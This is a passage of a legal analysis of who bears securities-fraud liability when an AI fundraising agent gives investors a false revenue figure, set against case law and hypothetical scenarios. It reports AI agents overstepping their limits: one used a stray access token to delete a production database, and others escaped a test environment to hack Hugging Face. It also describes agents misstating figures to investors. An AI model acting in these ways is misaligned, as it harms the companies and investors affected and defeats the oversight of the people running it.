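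Ferguson also said audit trails had shown AI agents doing what people told them to do. This claim is less convincing because it depends on how broadly one reads the instruction. A founder who tells an AI agent to raise money has not told it to misstate revenue. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that broke the written safety rules of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds. But PocketOS had left the token within the agent's reach, so the case weakens Ferguson's factual claim more than his conclusion about responsibility.

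The remarks have little legal force because, as Brinsa points out, no rule, statute or court decision supports them. The FTC also generally leaves securities fraud to the SEC, so Ferguson's position would matter more to a startup's customers than to its investors.

Ferguson's view of supplier liability is narrower than the hammer remark might suggest. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that the supplier of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order in December 2025. On the day of his dissent, Ferguson supported a case against another company, DoNotPay, for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. By that reasoning, a vendor whose agent misleads investors would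 be responsible if it knew or had reason to know of the misuse, or if it misdescribed the agent, but not merely because the agent could mislead them.

### Who "makes" an AI agent's statement?

Rule 10b-5(b) applies to a person who makes an untrue statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker is whoever has "ultimate authority" over the statement, including its content and whether and how it is communicated.

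Janus Capital Group created a mutual fund business, Janus Investment Fund, and a separate company that advised and administered it. The prospectuses indicated that the funds would discourage market timing, a strategy that exploits delays in how mutual funds value their holdings. New York's attorney general then alleged that the adviser had allowed it. Investors withdrew money, the adviser's fees fell, and Janus Capital Group's shares lost about a quarter of their value. Its shareholders sued the group and the adviser, arguing that both had been closely involved in writing the prospectuses.

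The Court ruled against them five to four, holding that only the fund had made the statements because it was legally separate from the adviser and had the final say. Justice Thomas compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who may draft every word of a speech that the politician makes. Krueger-Wyman (2012), in *Making a Statement About Private Securities Litigation*, reads the opinion as also requiring attribution. On this reading, a party makes a statement only if it controls the statement and the audience has some basis for attributing it to that party.

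An AI agent cannot be the maker, because it is not a person or a legal entity. The startup fits the definition well. It decided what its agent could discuss, it could have reviewed the agent's messages or turned it off, and the messages went out in its name. The *Janus* test depends on who has authority over a statement, and a company that chooses not to read its agent's messages still has that authority, even if nobody exercised it over the particular sentence about revenue. This seems the most natural reading of the test, though the Supreme Court has not applied it to an AI agent.

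Whether a founder who never read the message made the statement is a closer question. *Janus* involved separate companies, and Krueger-Wyman argues that its rule also protects insiders who help prepare their own company's statements. If so, only the startup made the statement. However, lower courts have often treated officers who sign or deliver a company's statement as makers too. If an AI agent writes from the founder's email account and signs the founder's name, investors would have good evidence that the statement is attributed to the founder. A founder with no employees, like Polsia's, would also struggle to name anyone else with ultimate authority over the statement. Even then, investors would have to prove the founder's own scienter, which would be easy in case A but not in case C.

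Justice Breyer's dissent raised a related case, in which dishonest managers write a false prospectus and deceive an honest board into issuing it. Under the majority's rule, the board would be an innocent maker of the statement, and the guilty managers would not count as makers. When an AI agent writes the false statement, the startup may also be an innocent maker, but there may be no guilty writer.

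### People who spread the statement or help

The Supreme Court partly answered Breyer's concern in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets, though he knew its assets were worth less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the content, so Lorenzo was not the maker of the statement. The Court still held him liable under paragraphs (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, because he had spread a falsehood with intent to defraud.

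This matters most in case A. A founder who reads the AI agent's memo, realizes that the revenue figure is false and forwards it to a fund is in much the same position as Lorenzo, even if only the startup made the statement. If the founder instead sees the false figure in the log and lets the agent keep sending it, investors could argue that this is also a scheme, but that would extend *Lorenzo*, where the defendant sent the emails himself. A founder who never saw the figure did not knowingly spread it.

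*Lorenzo* also offers suppliers some protection. The Court gave the example of a mailroom clerk, whose part in spreading a falsehood would typically not justify liability. A vendor whose servers automatically deliver millions of messages is in a similar position if it does not know their contents. *Lorenzo v. SEC and the Expansion of Scheme Liability* (Lieberman, 2021) would extend the decision to people who effectively write a false statement or are responsible for its reaching investors. That approach might give investors a claim against a vendor that deliberately wrote false answers into its agent's instructions, but it would not help them against one that had merely built an unreliable agent.

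Investors cannot avoid these limits by accusing the vendor of helping. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot sue anyone for aiding and abetting a violation of section 10(b), whatever the helper knew. The bank in that case was the trustee for a bond issue and had been warned about the value of the land that secured the bonds. It agreed to delay an independent review until after the next bonds had been sold, and the issuer later defaulted.

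*Stoneridge* (2008), the case that lists the six elements of a private claim, applied similar reasoning to business partners. A cable company, Charter Communications, overpaid two suppliers by $20 for each cable box, and they returned the money by buying advertising from it, which let Charter report the payments as revenue. Charter's investors lost their claim against the suppliers because they had not seen what the suppliers did and so had not relied on it. Most investors can't see an AI vendor's choice of model, instructions and tests either. But a vendor that publishes its own assurance for investors, for example that its agent checks every figure against the books, has made a statement that investors may have relied on.

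The SEC has more room. Congress responded to *Central Bank* in 1995 with section 20(e) of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets the SEC, but not private investors, sue those who help violators. In its current form it covers anyone who "knowingly or recklessly" gives substantial assistance. The SEC could therefore pursue a vendor that had ignored repeated complaints about its agent inflating revenue, but only if someone else had committed the underlying violation. If nobody at the startup had scienter, there may be no violation for the vendor to have aided. (Control-person liability, which reaches those who control a violator, also depends on an underlying violation.)

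The model's developer is even less directly involved, and typically does not know that the startup exists, let alone what its revenue is. To hold the developer liable under Rule 10b-5, an investor would need to show something unusual, such as that the developer knew of the false figure and took part in sending it, or that it made its own false statement about the investment.

### Developers and the Hugging Face attack

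The main test of developer liability so far concerns hacking. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21 and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

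The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in a complaint dated September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the complaint relies on California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, rather than the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

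This early test of AB 316 shows how much a plaintiff must still prove under the statute. Even if OpenAI cannot blame its agents, LASST must show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. But OpenAI could have known that without knowing that the agents were inside another company's computers. Investors would face the same difficulty in case B, where the founder ignored warnings about the AI agent but did not know that this particular figure was false. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI may argue that the victim was Hugging Face, not LASST.

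California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on November 16. It alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Both cases are at an early stage, and the coverage mentions no ruling in either.

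Bonta's suit relies on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state seeks court orders, repayment of profits and $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's own promises about safety were deceptive, and this part of the complaint is the closest to a dispute over fundraising. A developer that overstates its model's reliability has made that statement itself, so a plaintiff does not need to attribute the model's behavior to the developer.

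OpenAI both built and ran the Hugging Face agents, which limits the comparison with a fundraising agent. A win for either plaintiff would not decide who is responsible when one company builds a model and another deploys it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts consider this unsettled. They also note that the main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under current law. His warning is plausible for crimes that require intent, but it fits the startup's false figure less well, because investors may have claims against the company that don't require intent.

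Investors who want to sue a developer may not be able to rely on ordinary product liability or negligence law. Strict product liability generally covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product, not money lost in a bad investment. Courts are also cautious about negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties never dealt with each other. Congress could change this, and Stanciuc describes two proposals. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so it would not cover a false revenue figure. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which could help investors if its definition of harm included financial loss.

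Anthropic told prospective investors in its prospectus that agentic AI raises significant and unpredictable legal risks, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports a warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. These warnings show that Anthropic, a leading developer, does not expect its distance from the final user to protect it completely. They are not an admission that it would be liable, because companies disclose risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later claims that they concealed them.

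### Contracts that shift the loss

A startup that has to compensate its investors may try to recover the money from the vendor, but its contract with the vendor will probably make this difficult. Software suppliers commonly disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of their product's output, cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over some period, and require the customer to cover claims that arise from its use of the product. The vendor may have accepted similar terms from the model's developer.

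The funds' loss can be far larger than what the startup can recover from the vendor. At the startup's true revenue, the stake that the funds bought for $20 million was worth about $13.3 million, so they overpaid by roughly $6.7 million. If the vendor charged $3,000 a month and capped its liability at a year's fees, the startup could recover at most $36,000, or about half a percent of that loss. The startup could try to negotiate a higher cap, but a small company may have little power to change a large supplier's standard terms.

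Such a contract binds only the companies that agreed to it, so the investors could still sue the vendor, although they would still face the obstacles in securities and negligence law. AB 316 does not prevent the startup from blaming the vendor either, since the statute still allows evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". In a California negligence case, the startup could argue that the vendor instructed the AI agent to annualize the best month, but it could not assign a share of the fault to the agent itself.

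Courts may also refuse to enforce a contract that protects a knowing wrongdoer. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), a federal appeals court refused to let an underwriter, a firm that helps a company sell its shares, recover its losses from the company under an indemnity. The underwriter had known that the offering document was misleading. A court could likewise refuse to make the startup pay the vendor's share if the vendor knew its agent was giving investors false figures. An innocent vendor would have a better chance of enforcing the indemnity, but would recover little if the startup had already spent the $20 million.

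## What state of mind must be proved, and can careless deployment amount to it?

An investor who has tied the $9.0 million figure to the startup must still prove scienter. If the founder never saw the message, the claim against the founder usually depends on how careless the founder was. Ordinary negligence is not enough under Rule 10b-5. Lower courts accept recklessness, but they have not settled when deploying an AI agent is reckless.

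### From negligence to recklessness

The Supreme Court ruled out liability for negligence in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). For more than 20 years Leston Nay, the president of a Chicago brokerage firm, took customers' money for high-yield "escrow" accounts that did not exist. After the fraud came to light in 1968, the customers sued the firm's auditor, Ernst & Ernst. They argued that a proper audit would have uncovered Nay's rule that nobody else could open his mail, and that this would have led to the discovery of the fraud. They accused the auditor of "inexcusable negligence" but expressly not of intentional fraud.

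The Court held that investors cannot win damages under Rule 10b-5 without showing "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". It relied partly on the wording of section 10(b), since terms such as "manipulative" and "device" suggest deliberate conduct. It also pointed out that Congress had expressly allowed some other securities claims for negligence but had put procedural limits on them, which investors could have avoided if negligence were enough under section 10(b). The decision helps a founder whose only fault was testing an AI agent badly, because the auditor was also accused only of negligence. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under the rule too.

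A footnote in *Hochfelder* left open whether recklessness could ever be enough, and lower courts have since accepted that it can. Many use a definition from *Franke v. Midwestern Oklahoma Development Authority* (1976), quoted in the legal blog post *Can AI Act With Scienter?* That definition requires an extreme departure from ordinary care, worse than even inexcusable negligence. The conduct must also create a danger of misleading buyers or sellers that the defendant knew about or that was "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it".

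Courts disagree about how close recklessness must come to intent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires "deliberate recklessness", so a careless founder may be safer there than in New York. The Supreme Court left open in 1976 whether recklessness is enough, and it still hasn't decided.

### What investors must plead before they see the log

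The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also requires private investors to state particular facts in their complaint that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The Harvard Law Review's *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007) explains that appeals courts disagreed about how much this demanded until the Supreme Court decided *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007).

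Investors in Tellabs, which made equipment for fiber-optic networks, accused the company and its chief executive of misrepresenting demand for its products. The Court held that the alleged facts, considered together, must make a guilty state of mind a cogent explanation and "at least as compelling" as any innocent one. If the two explanations are equally convincing, the case goes ahead.

When an AI agent makes a false claim, the company that deployed it can offer the innocent explanation that the software made a mistake and nobody noticed. The experiments with simulated businesses make this explanation more believable, because the agents in them often made false claims but rarely stated an intention to deceive. To make their own account equally believable, investors need facts about people, such as who received a warning about the agent, when they received it, and what it contained.

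The company holds most of those facts. The Act normally suspends discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, while the court considers whether to dismiss the case. The company must preserve the agent's log during that time but doesn't have to produce it. *Operational AI Washing* (King, Roman and Lucien, 2026), written by defense lawyers at the firm Akerman, advises companies to seek dismissal before discovery begins.

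Existing shareholders can sometimes inspect company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, but amendments in 2025 largely limited that right to formal documents such as board minutes, which are unlikely to include an agent's log. The funds' correspondence may help more. If they compare their emails and find that the agent gave all of them the same inflated figure for two months, it becomes harder to believe that nobody noticed. The SEC is in a better position because it can subpoena the log before it sues, and the Act's "strong inference" rule doesn't apply to its cases.

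### Which facts would make deployment reckless?

*Can AI Act With Scienter?* suggests that the question may become whether using AI to draft disclosure documents is reckless in itself. It probably isn't. AI models are widely known to make mistakes, but spreadsheets and junior analysts make them too, and using any of them is hardly an extreme departure from ordinary care. To prove recklessness, investors would need evidence about the particular agent and what the founder knew about it.

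The founder's own test results could help prove state of mind. Suppose they showed that the agent misstated revenue in one of every ten answers. If 20 investors each ask about revenue once and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one receives a false figure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. At an error rate of 2 percent, it is still about 33 percent. A founder who knew of the 10 percent rate and let the agent keep answering without review could not plausibly claim to be surprised by a false answer. Published studies of other agents are much weaker evidence, because error rates vary widely between models and tasks.

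A warning about the same mistake is more damaging than a general error rate. If an engineer told the founder that the agent kept multiplying the best month by 12, the founder knew what was false and why. King and colleagues argue that internal warnings show a company debating its problems rather than covering them up. That argument is fair if the founder investigated the warning and had a reason to continue, but weak if the founder ignored it. They also concede that the defense fails when internal records show specific known risks and the company's disclosures are generic.

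An agent without access to the company's accounts can only repeat old documents or guess, but quoting an exact revenue figure implies that the company has a basis for it. Under section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US case law on civil wrongs, a person who knows that a statement lacks the basis it implies can commit fraud without knowing that the statement is false. Federal courts don't have to follow that rule under Rule 10b-5, but it supports a finding of recklessness against a founder who let the agent quote current revenue knowing it could not see the books. Giving the agent access would not be enough to clear the founder, because the simulated agents often misstated payments soon after reading the ledger.

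Pressure to close the round does little by itself to prove the founder's state of mind, because almost every startup needs money and courts give little weight to motives that nearly all companies share. The pressure would matter more if the founder had acted on it, for instance by ending human review of the agent's answers because the review was slowing the round.

The clearest evidence is that the founder learned of a false statement and did not correct it. In *Aaron*, Peter Aaron supervised salespeople at a brokerage firm. A lawyer for a company whose shares they were selling told him that they were making false claims about the company. The trial judge found that Aaron intentionally failed to stop them. The Supreme Court sent the case back only because the appeals court had treated negligence as enough.

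A founder who finds the $9.0 million figure in the log before closing, and lets the agent repeat it, is in a similar position. If the agent never repeats it, the founder can argue that nobody had a guilty state of mind when the message went out. But several courts recognize a duty to correct a statement that the speaker later discovers was false when made, and at this point the funds have not yet paid. A founder who learns of the error only after closing did not have scienter when the funds bought their shares, though that knowledge would count toward scienter in the next round.

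### Must recklessness concern the particular statement?

Defendants will object that most of this evidence concerns the agent rather than the particular statement. A founder can know that the agent sometimes gets revenue wrong without knowing that it got this answer wrong. If the agent has a 10 percent error rate and answers 20 investors, at least one will probably receive a false figure, but each answer is still 90 percent likely to be right. *Hochfelder* supports the objection, because the customers there also complained of a bad process that let a particular fraud through. If knowing that an agent is fallible were enough, almost any company that deployed one would be reckless the first time the agent made a mistake, and recklessness would be no different from negligence.

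The objection goes too far if it requires knowledge of the exact sentence, because the *Franke* definition refers to a danger of misleading buyers or sellers. A founder who sent investors randomly chosen revenue figures could not escape liability by pointing out that some might have been correct.

A sensible middle position is to require evidence about the kind of statement that turned out to be false. Repeated warnings that the agent inflated revenue would support scienter for a false revenue figure, but warnings that it booked meetings at the wrong time would not, even though they also show it was unreliable. This would respect the limit in *Hochfelder* without rewarding a founder for avoiding the details.

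### How prosecutors prove that executives lied about AI

Most recent securities fraud cases about AI involve people who allegedly lied about it, a practice lawyers call AI washing. The evidence of scienter in these cases is largely what executives knew.

The case closest to a startup's financing concerns Albert Saniger, founder of Nate, whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retail website. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he raised more than $42 million on false claims about that technology. In February 2020 an investor asked how often a human had to step in, and Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time. According to the SEC, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were then completing nearly every order by hand.

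To prove that Saniger knew this, the SEC relies on regular updates in which engineers told him that they had no working AI. In June 2021, the month Nate's second round closed, an employee confirmed to him on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The complaint also alleges that he did not correct his earlier claims when he asked the same investors for more money, and that he sold $3 million of his own shares.

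The parallel criminal case adds evidence of concealment. The Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* states that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees to keep the rate secret. Such concealment suggests that he knew what the rate showed and thought others would care.

These remain allegations. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of such cases, reported in June that Saniger had pleaded not guilty. Pretrial motions were due in September, and a status conference was set for November 5, 2026. The SEC's civil case was moving more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain. Quinn Emanuel calls the matter the first of its kind to head toward trial rather than settlement, so it could show how much evidence of knowledge a jury requires.

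Insider testimony, like messages, can help prove state of mind. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman of falsely telling investors that an automatic trading platform was running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement.

Investors in case C would have no such message or witness. If the agent's log showed that it fetched the correct $6.0 million from the accounts and then wrote $9.0 million, that would be strong evidence that the company's systems held the true figure, but it would not show that the founder had read it. The engineers' updates to Saniger matter because they reached a person who then spoke to investors. An AI agent can fetch the data and write to investors without anyone at the company seeing the data or the message.

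In November 2026, the Justice Department launched a Super Intelligence Task Force to pursue people and companies that use AI for fraud (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). Stephen Weiss, one of its leaders, said the department would also push companies to keep tight controls so that their AI works as planned. This does not make weak controls a crime. Prosecutors must still prove willful securities fraud beyond a reasonable doubt, which is harder than proving recklessness in a civil case.

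### Opinions and forecasts

Some statements express the speaker's beliefs, so whether they are false also depends on someone's state of mind. The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later alleged that the company had taken kickbacks from those drug makers.

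In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it includes a false statement of fact, or if it misleads by omission. Justice Kagan's example of an omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, though investors would expect it to have done so. The case concerned a provision on registration documents that requires no scienter, but lower courts have also applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

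Suppose an AI agent writes, "We believe our customers will stay for years," when nobody at the startup has considered the question. Investors could argue that the statement is false because no one held that belief, and the company could reply that no one disbelieved it either. Investors would probably do better with the omission argument, because the sentence implies that somebody looked at customer data before forming a view. Under Rule 10b-5, they would still have to show that someone knew nobody had done so, or was reckless about it. By contrast, when founders personally state opinions they disbelieve, the same evidence usually proves both falsity and scienter.

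Stating a claim as an opinion can help a company in court. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, describe a decision dismissing a suit over GitLab's claims about its AI platform, partly because the company had used phrases such as "we believe". A company that had its agent begin every answer that way would gain little protection for a revenue figure, because an investor would naturally assume that the company had checked its books first.

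Forecasts are also partly statements of belief, and in 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for some of them. It protects a forecast that the company labels as one and accompanies with meaningful warnings. Even without adequate warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false, so recklessness is not enough. For a company's forecast, they must prove that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge. A listed company could therefore have a strong defense if its AI agent issued a forecast that no executive had approved.

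The startup cannot use this protection. PolicyRisk's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* explains that it covers only companies that must file reports with the SEC, along with certain people who speak for them or work on their offerings. The statute also excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Both limits exclude companies with no history of public reports against which investors could judge a forecast. A startup whose agent projects $20 million of revenue by December could face liability for recklessness, while a listed company making the same projection might not.

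Private companies can still benefit from warnings under a separate, court-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". It protects forecasts that come with specific warnings about what could go wrong. Warnings can also weaken the inference of scienter. Pao and colleagues report that in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's self-driving claims. Tesla had warned investors that the technology was highly complex and constantly changing, which made it harder to infer that missed deadlines were fraudulent.

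A startup could have its agent attach similar warnings to its projections, but they would not excuse a false statement about the past. For example, a warning that "revenue may fall short of our plan" would not correct a false claim that "our ARR is $9.0 million".

### The founder in cases A, B and C

In case A, the founder knew the figure was false. If the founder forwarded it, or counts as its maker, scienter should be easy to prove once investors have the evidence, but pleading it could still be difficult. A report to the board that same week showing ARR of $6.0 million would probably support a strong inference of scienter, because the founder would struggle to give an innocent explanation for telling the board one number and letting investors hear another.

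Case B depends on what the warnings said. If an engineer twice told the founder that the agent was annualizing the company's best month, and the founder left it running because the round was nearly closed, a court could well find recklessness. The founder knew of the danger, the warnings concerned the same kind of statement that misled investors, and correcting the instructions would have taken minutes. If the warnings said only that the agent "makes things up sometimes", the founder would have a much better argument that the conduct was merely negligent, particularly in the Ninth Circuit. Investors who could plead only that employees had unspecified concerns would probably lose before discovery.

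The founder in case C almost certainly lacked scienter. The founder tested and supervised the agent carefully, which is close to the opposite of an extreme departure from ordinary care, and had no warning, so there was no known or obvious danger to ignore. The same is true in case D, despite the line about closing the round, because the founder neither wrote that line nor read it before the sale. In both cases, investors would have to show that the company itself had scienter or bring a claim that does not require it.

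## Can a company have intent when no person in it did?

Under current US law, a company almost certainly cannot have intent when no person in it did. A company acts through its employees and legal agents, and it "can likewise only have scienter through them", as Judge McKeown (2015) wrote in *In re ChinaCast Education Corporation Securities Litigation*. The Columbia Law Review article *Scienter* calls describing a corporation's intent "both an unnatural and a necessary exercise". Appeals courts disagree about which people's states of mind count and how much investors must know about those people before suing. A court applying any of their tests would be unlikely to find scienter in case C. Case D is harder because its log contains what looks like a motive, but investors would still have to persuade a court that a line of text written by software can be the company's intent.

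### Whose state of mind counts?

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applies one of the narrowest tests. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), it held that courts should look for intent in the officials who made, issued, ordered or approved a statement, or who supplied information or wording for it. Investors cannot combine what different people in the company knew. According to Ligansky's *Speech Without Speakers* (2024), INSpire's chief executive had predicted that new contracts would bring in more than $30 million in their first year, although the company's software could not handle the work. A few days later he sold shares for a profit of more than $2 million. The court attributed his knowledge to INSpire because he was speaking for it.

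In case C, the founder authorized the AI agent to answer investors but had no reason to doubt its answers, and the bookkeeper supplied accurate accounts. Neither had scienter, so under *Southland* the startup had none. The result is the same in case D, because the Fifth Circuit referred to an "individual corporate official or officials", and an AI agent is not an official. If a sales manager had put the $9.0 million figure into the agent's document store knowing it was false, the startup could have scienter even though its founder was innocent, because the manager would have supplied information for the statement.

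The Sixth Circuit counted more people's states of mind in *Ansfield et al. v. Omnicare et al* (2014), a different suit from the Omnicare case about opinions. Omnicare's head of internal audit had found false claims for government reimbursement, while the company kept telling investors it believed its billing was lawful. The court said the relevant people include anyone who made, authorized, prepared or reviewed a statement or supplied information for it, as well as directors and senior managers who later ratified, tolerated or recklessly disregarded it. Omnicare still won, because the investors had not alleged enough to make fraud as likely as an innocent explanation.

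Under this test, the startup could have scienter if a director read the AI agent's log the next day and let the false figure stand. The Washington Legal Foundation (2014), an advocacy group, objects that the Sixth Circuit's approach conflicts with *Janus*. That objection seems weak here because the startup plainly made the statement, and *Janus* concerned who makes a statement, not whose thoughts can prove a company's state of mind.

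The Sixth Circuit took its list from two law professors, Patricia Abril and Ann Morales Olazábal, but left out their last entry, "the corporation itself", as "highly theoretical". Abril and Olazábal were worried about companies whose policies or unspoken encouragement lead to wrongdoing without any single culprit. Even their full test might not cover the startup in case C or D, since its founder supervised the AI agent carefully and did not encourage wrongdoing.

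Ligansky criticizes tests that require a guilty speaker because a company can evade them by speaking only through people it shields from bad news. An AI agent would serve this purpose better than any employee because it can read the correct accounts and send a false figure without having a state of mind that a court recognizes. But a founder who deployed one for that reason would personally intend to deceive, so the evasion would work only if nobody could prove the founder's plan.

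### Falsehoods too large to be accidents

Investors often don't know who approved a company's statement. The Seventh Circuit addressed this problem in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), after the Supreme Court sent the case back to it. Judge Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold one million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors would not need to name the person responsible, because officials who knew the business would have had to approve so dramatic an announcement, and they would have known it was false.

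The facts of Tellabs were close to this example. The company told investors that demand for its new switching system was "very strong" when it had not shipped any. It described its older system as "still going strong" after its largest customer had halved its orders. Posner thought it very unlikely that senior managers had merely repeated someone else's mistake about the company's two most important products.

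The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a similar view that year in a case about Dynex Capital. The trial judge had dismissed the claims against two officers, as Law Journal Newsletters (2008) reports, but let the claims against Dynex and a related company continue. The Second Circuit agreed that investors need not always name a guilty officer. But it required facts strongly suggesting that someone whose intent counted as the company's had scienter, and these investors had not supplied them.

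This approach makes it easier to start a case, but a company still has intent only if someone in it did. The judge infers that a guilty person exists and lets the investors look for one. In case C there is no such person, so the startup should win once discovery shows that nobody read the message. Ligansky acknowledges that this approach can let a claim past dismissal even though nobody knowingly lied. A startup facing such a claim might settle to avoid the cost of discovery.

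The $9.0 million figure probably would not get investors even that far. Overstating the main measure of a startup's business by half is serious, but much less extreme than announcing a million car sales when there were none. More fundamentally, the General Motors inference depends on officials reviewing and approving the carmaker's annual sales announcement, whereas an AI agent may write to an investor without anyone reviewing the message. Investors who allege that the agent wrote the message by itself therefore weaken their own inference that somebody knew it was false.

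The Second Circuit later applied its rule strictly in *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020). Investors in two medical companies alleged that the companies had made false claims about a surgical gown that had failed quality tests. Three employees had testified about the failures in a consumer case in California, where the jury found intentional deception. The investors still lost, because they had shown no "connective tissue" between those employees and the statements. The employees' efforts to raise the alarm also suggested that they did not want to deceive anyone. The court said that investors could rely on how dramatic a falsehood was to show a company's intent only in "exceedingly rare" cases.

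The connection missing in *Jackson* was between the statement and a person with scienter. If an AI agent's log showed only that the agent had fetched the correct figure, it would not supply that connection, because it would link the agent's message only to a database.

Posner gave two examples that are even closer to the startup's situation. In the first, a clerk accidentally overstates earnings and senior managers announce the figure in good faith. The managers were at worst careless, so the company has no scienter. Case C is much the same, except that software made the mistake. In the second, an employee knowingly supplies a false figure to help the company. Posner noted that *Southland* implies the company would be liable even though its managers had merely failed to catch the lie, but he did not need to decide the point. On that view, investors would have a good claim if a human fundraiser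 had written the line in case D's log, but they probably have none if an AI agent wrote it.

### When an employee betrays the company

Imputation means treating a legal agent's knowledge or acts as those of the principal. Courts impute an employee's fraud to the company under the rules on scope of employment and apparent authority. Imputation gives companies a reason to choose employees carefully and supervise them.

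Under the adverse-interest exception, courts do not impute a person's knowledge to the principal if that person acted against the principal and purely for their own or someone else's purposes. A company robbed by its treasurer can therefore say it did not know of the theft. ChinaCast, an education company listed on Nasdaq, tried to use this exception against its shareholders.

According to the shareholders' complaint, ChinaCast's founder and chief executive, Ron Chan, moved $120 million of its assets to accounts he and his allies controlled and pledged another $37 million to secure loans unrelated to its business. Meanwhile, he assured investors that the company's auditors had never raised concerns about its cash. The trial judge dismissed the claim against ChinaCast because Chan had been stealing from it rather than helping it.

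The Ninth Circuit reversed. McKeown explained that the exception does not apply against outsiders who deal with the company in good faith and rely on the wrongdoer's apparent authority. ChinaCast had chosen Chan to speak for it and sign its filings. Its board had also allegedly ignored a warning from the auditor Deloitte about weak financial controls, months before the transfers began. Because the company had trusted Chan, it should bear the loss rather than the shareholders who believed him. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *In re ChinaCast Education Corp. Securities Litigation*, concludes that the decision effectively removes the exception as a defense when investors rely on the market price.

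Posner, by contrast, had concluded that a company would not be guilty of fraud if a low-level employee embezzled millions and hid the theft, causing the company to misstate its assets. The two positions are compatible if liability depends on who spoke to investors. Posner's embezzler deceived the managers, who then made an honest mistake in public, whereas Chan lied to shareholders himself.

A startup could adapt ChinaCast's argument and say that its AI agent acted against the company's interests by breaking its instructions and exposing the company to lawsuits. The line in case D's log would undercut this argument, as it would undercut a claim that the agent was on a frolic. *ChinaCast* would also favor the funds, because they relied in good faith on an agent that the startup had presented as its spokesperson.

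But that argument would matter to the funds only if there was a guilty state of mind to impute. Chan had one, but nobody in case C did. In case D, the only candidate is the AI agent, which cannot be a legal agent because the Restatement limits that role to persons.

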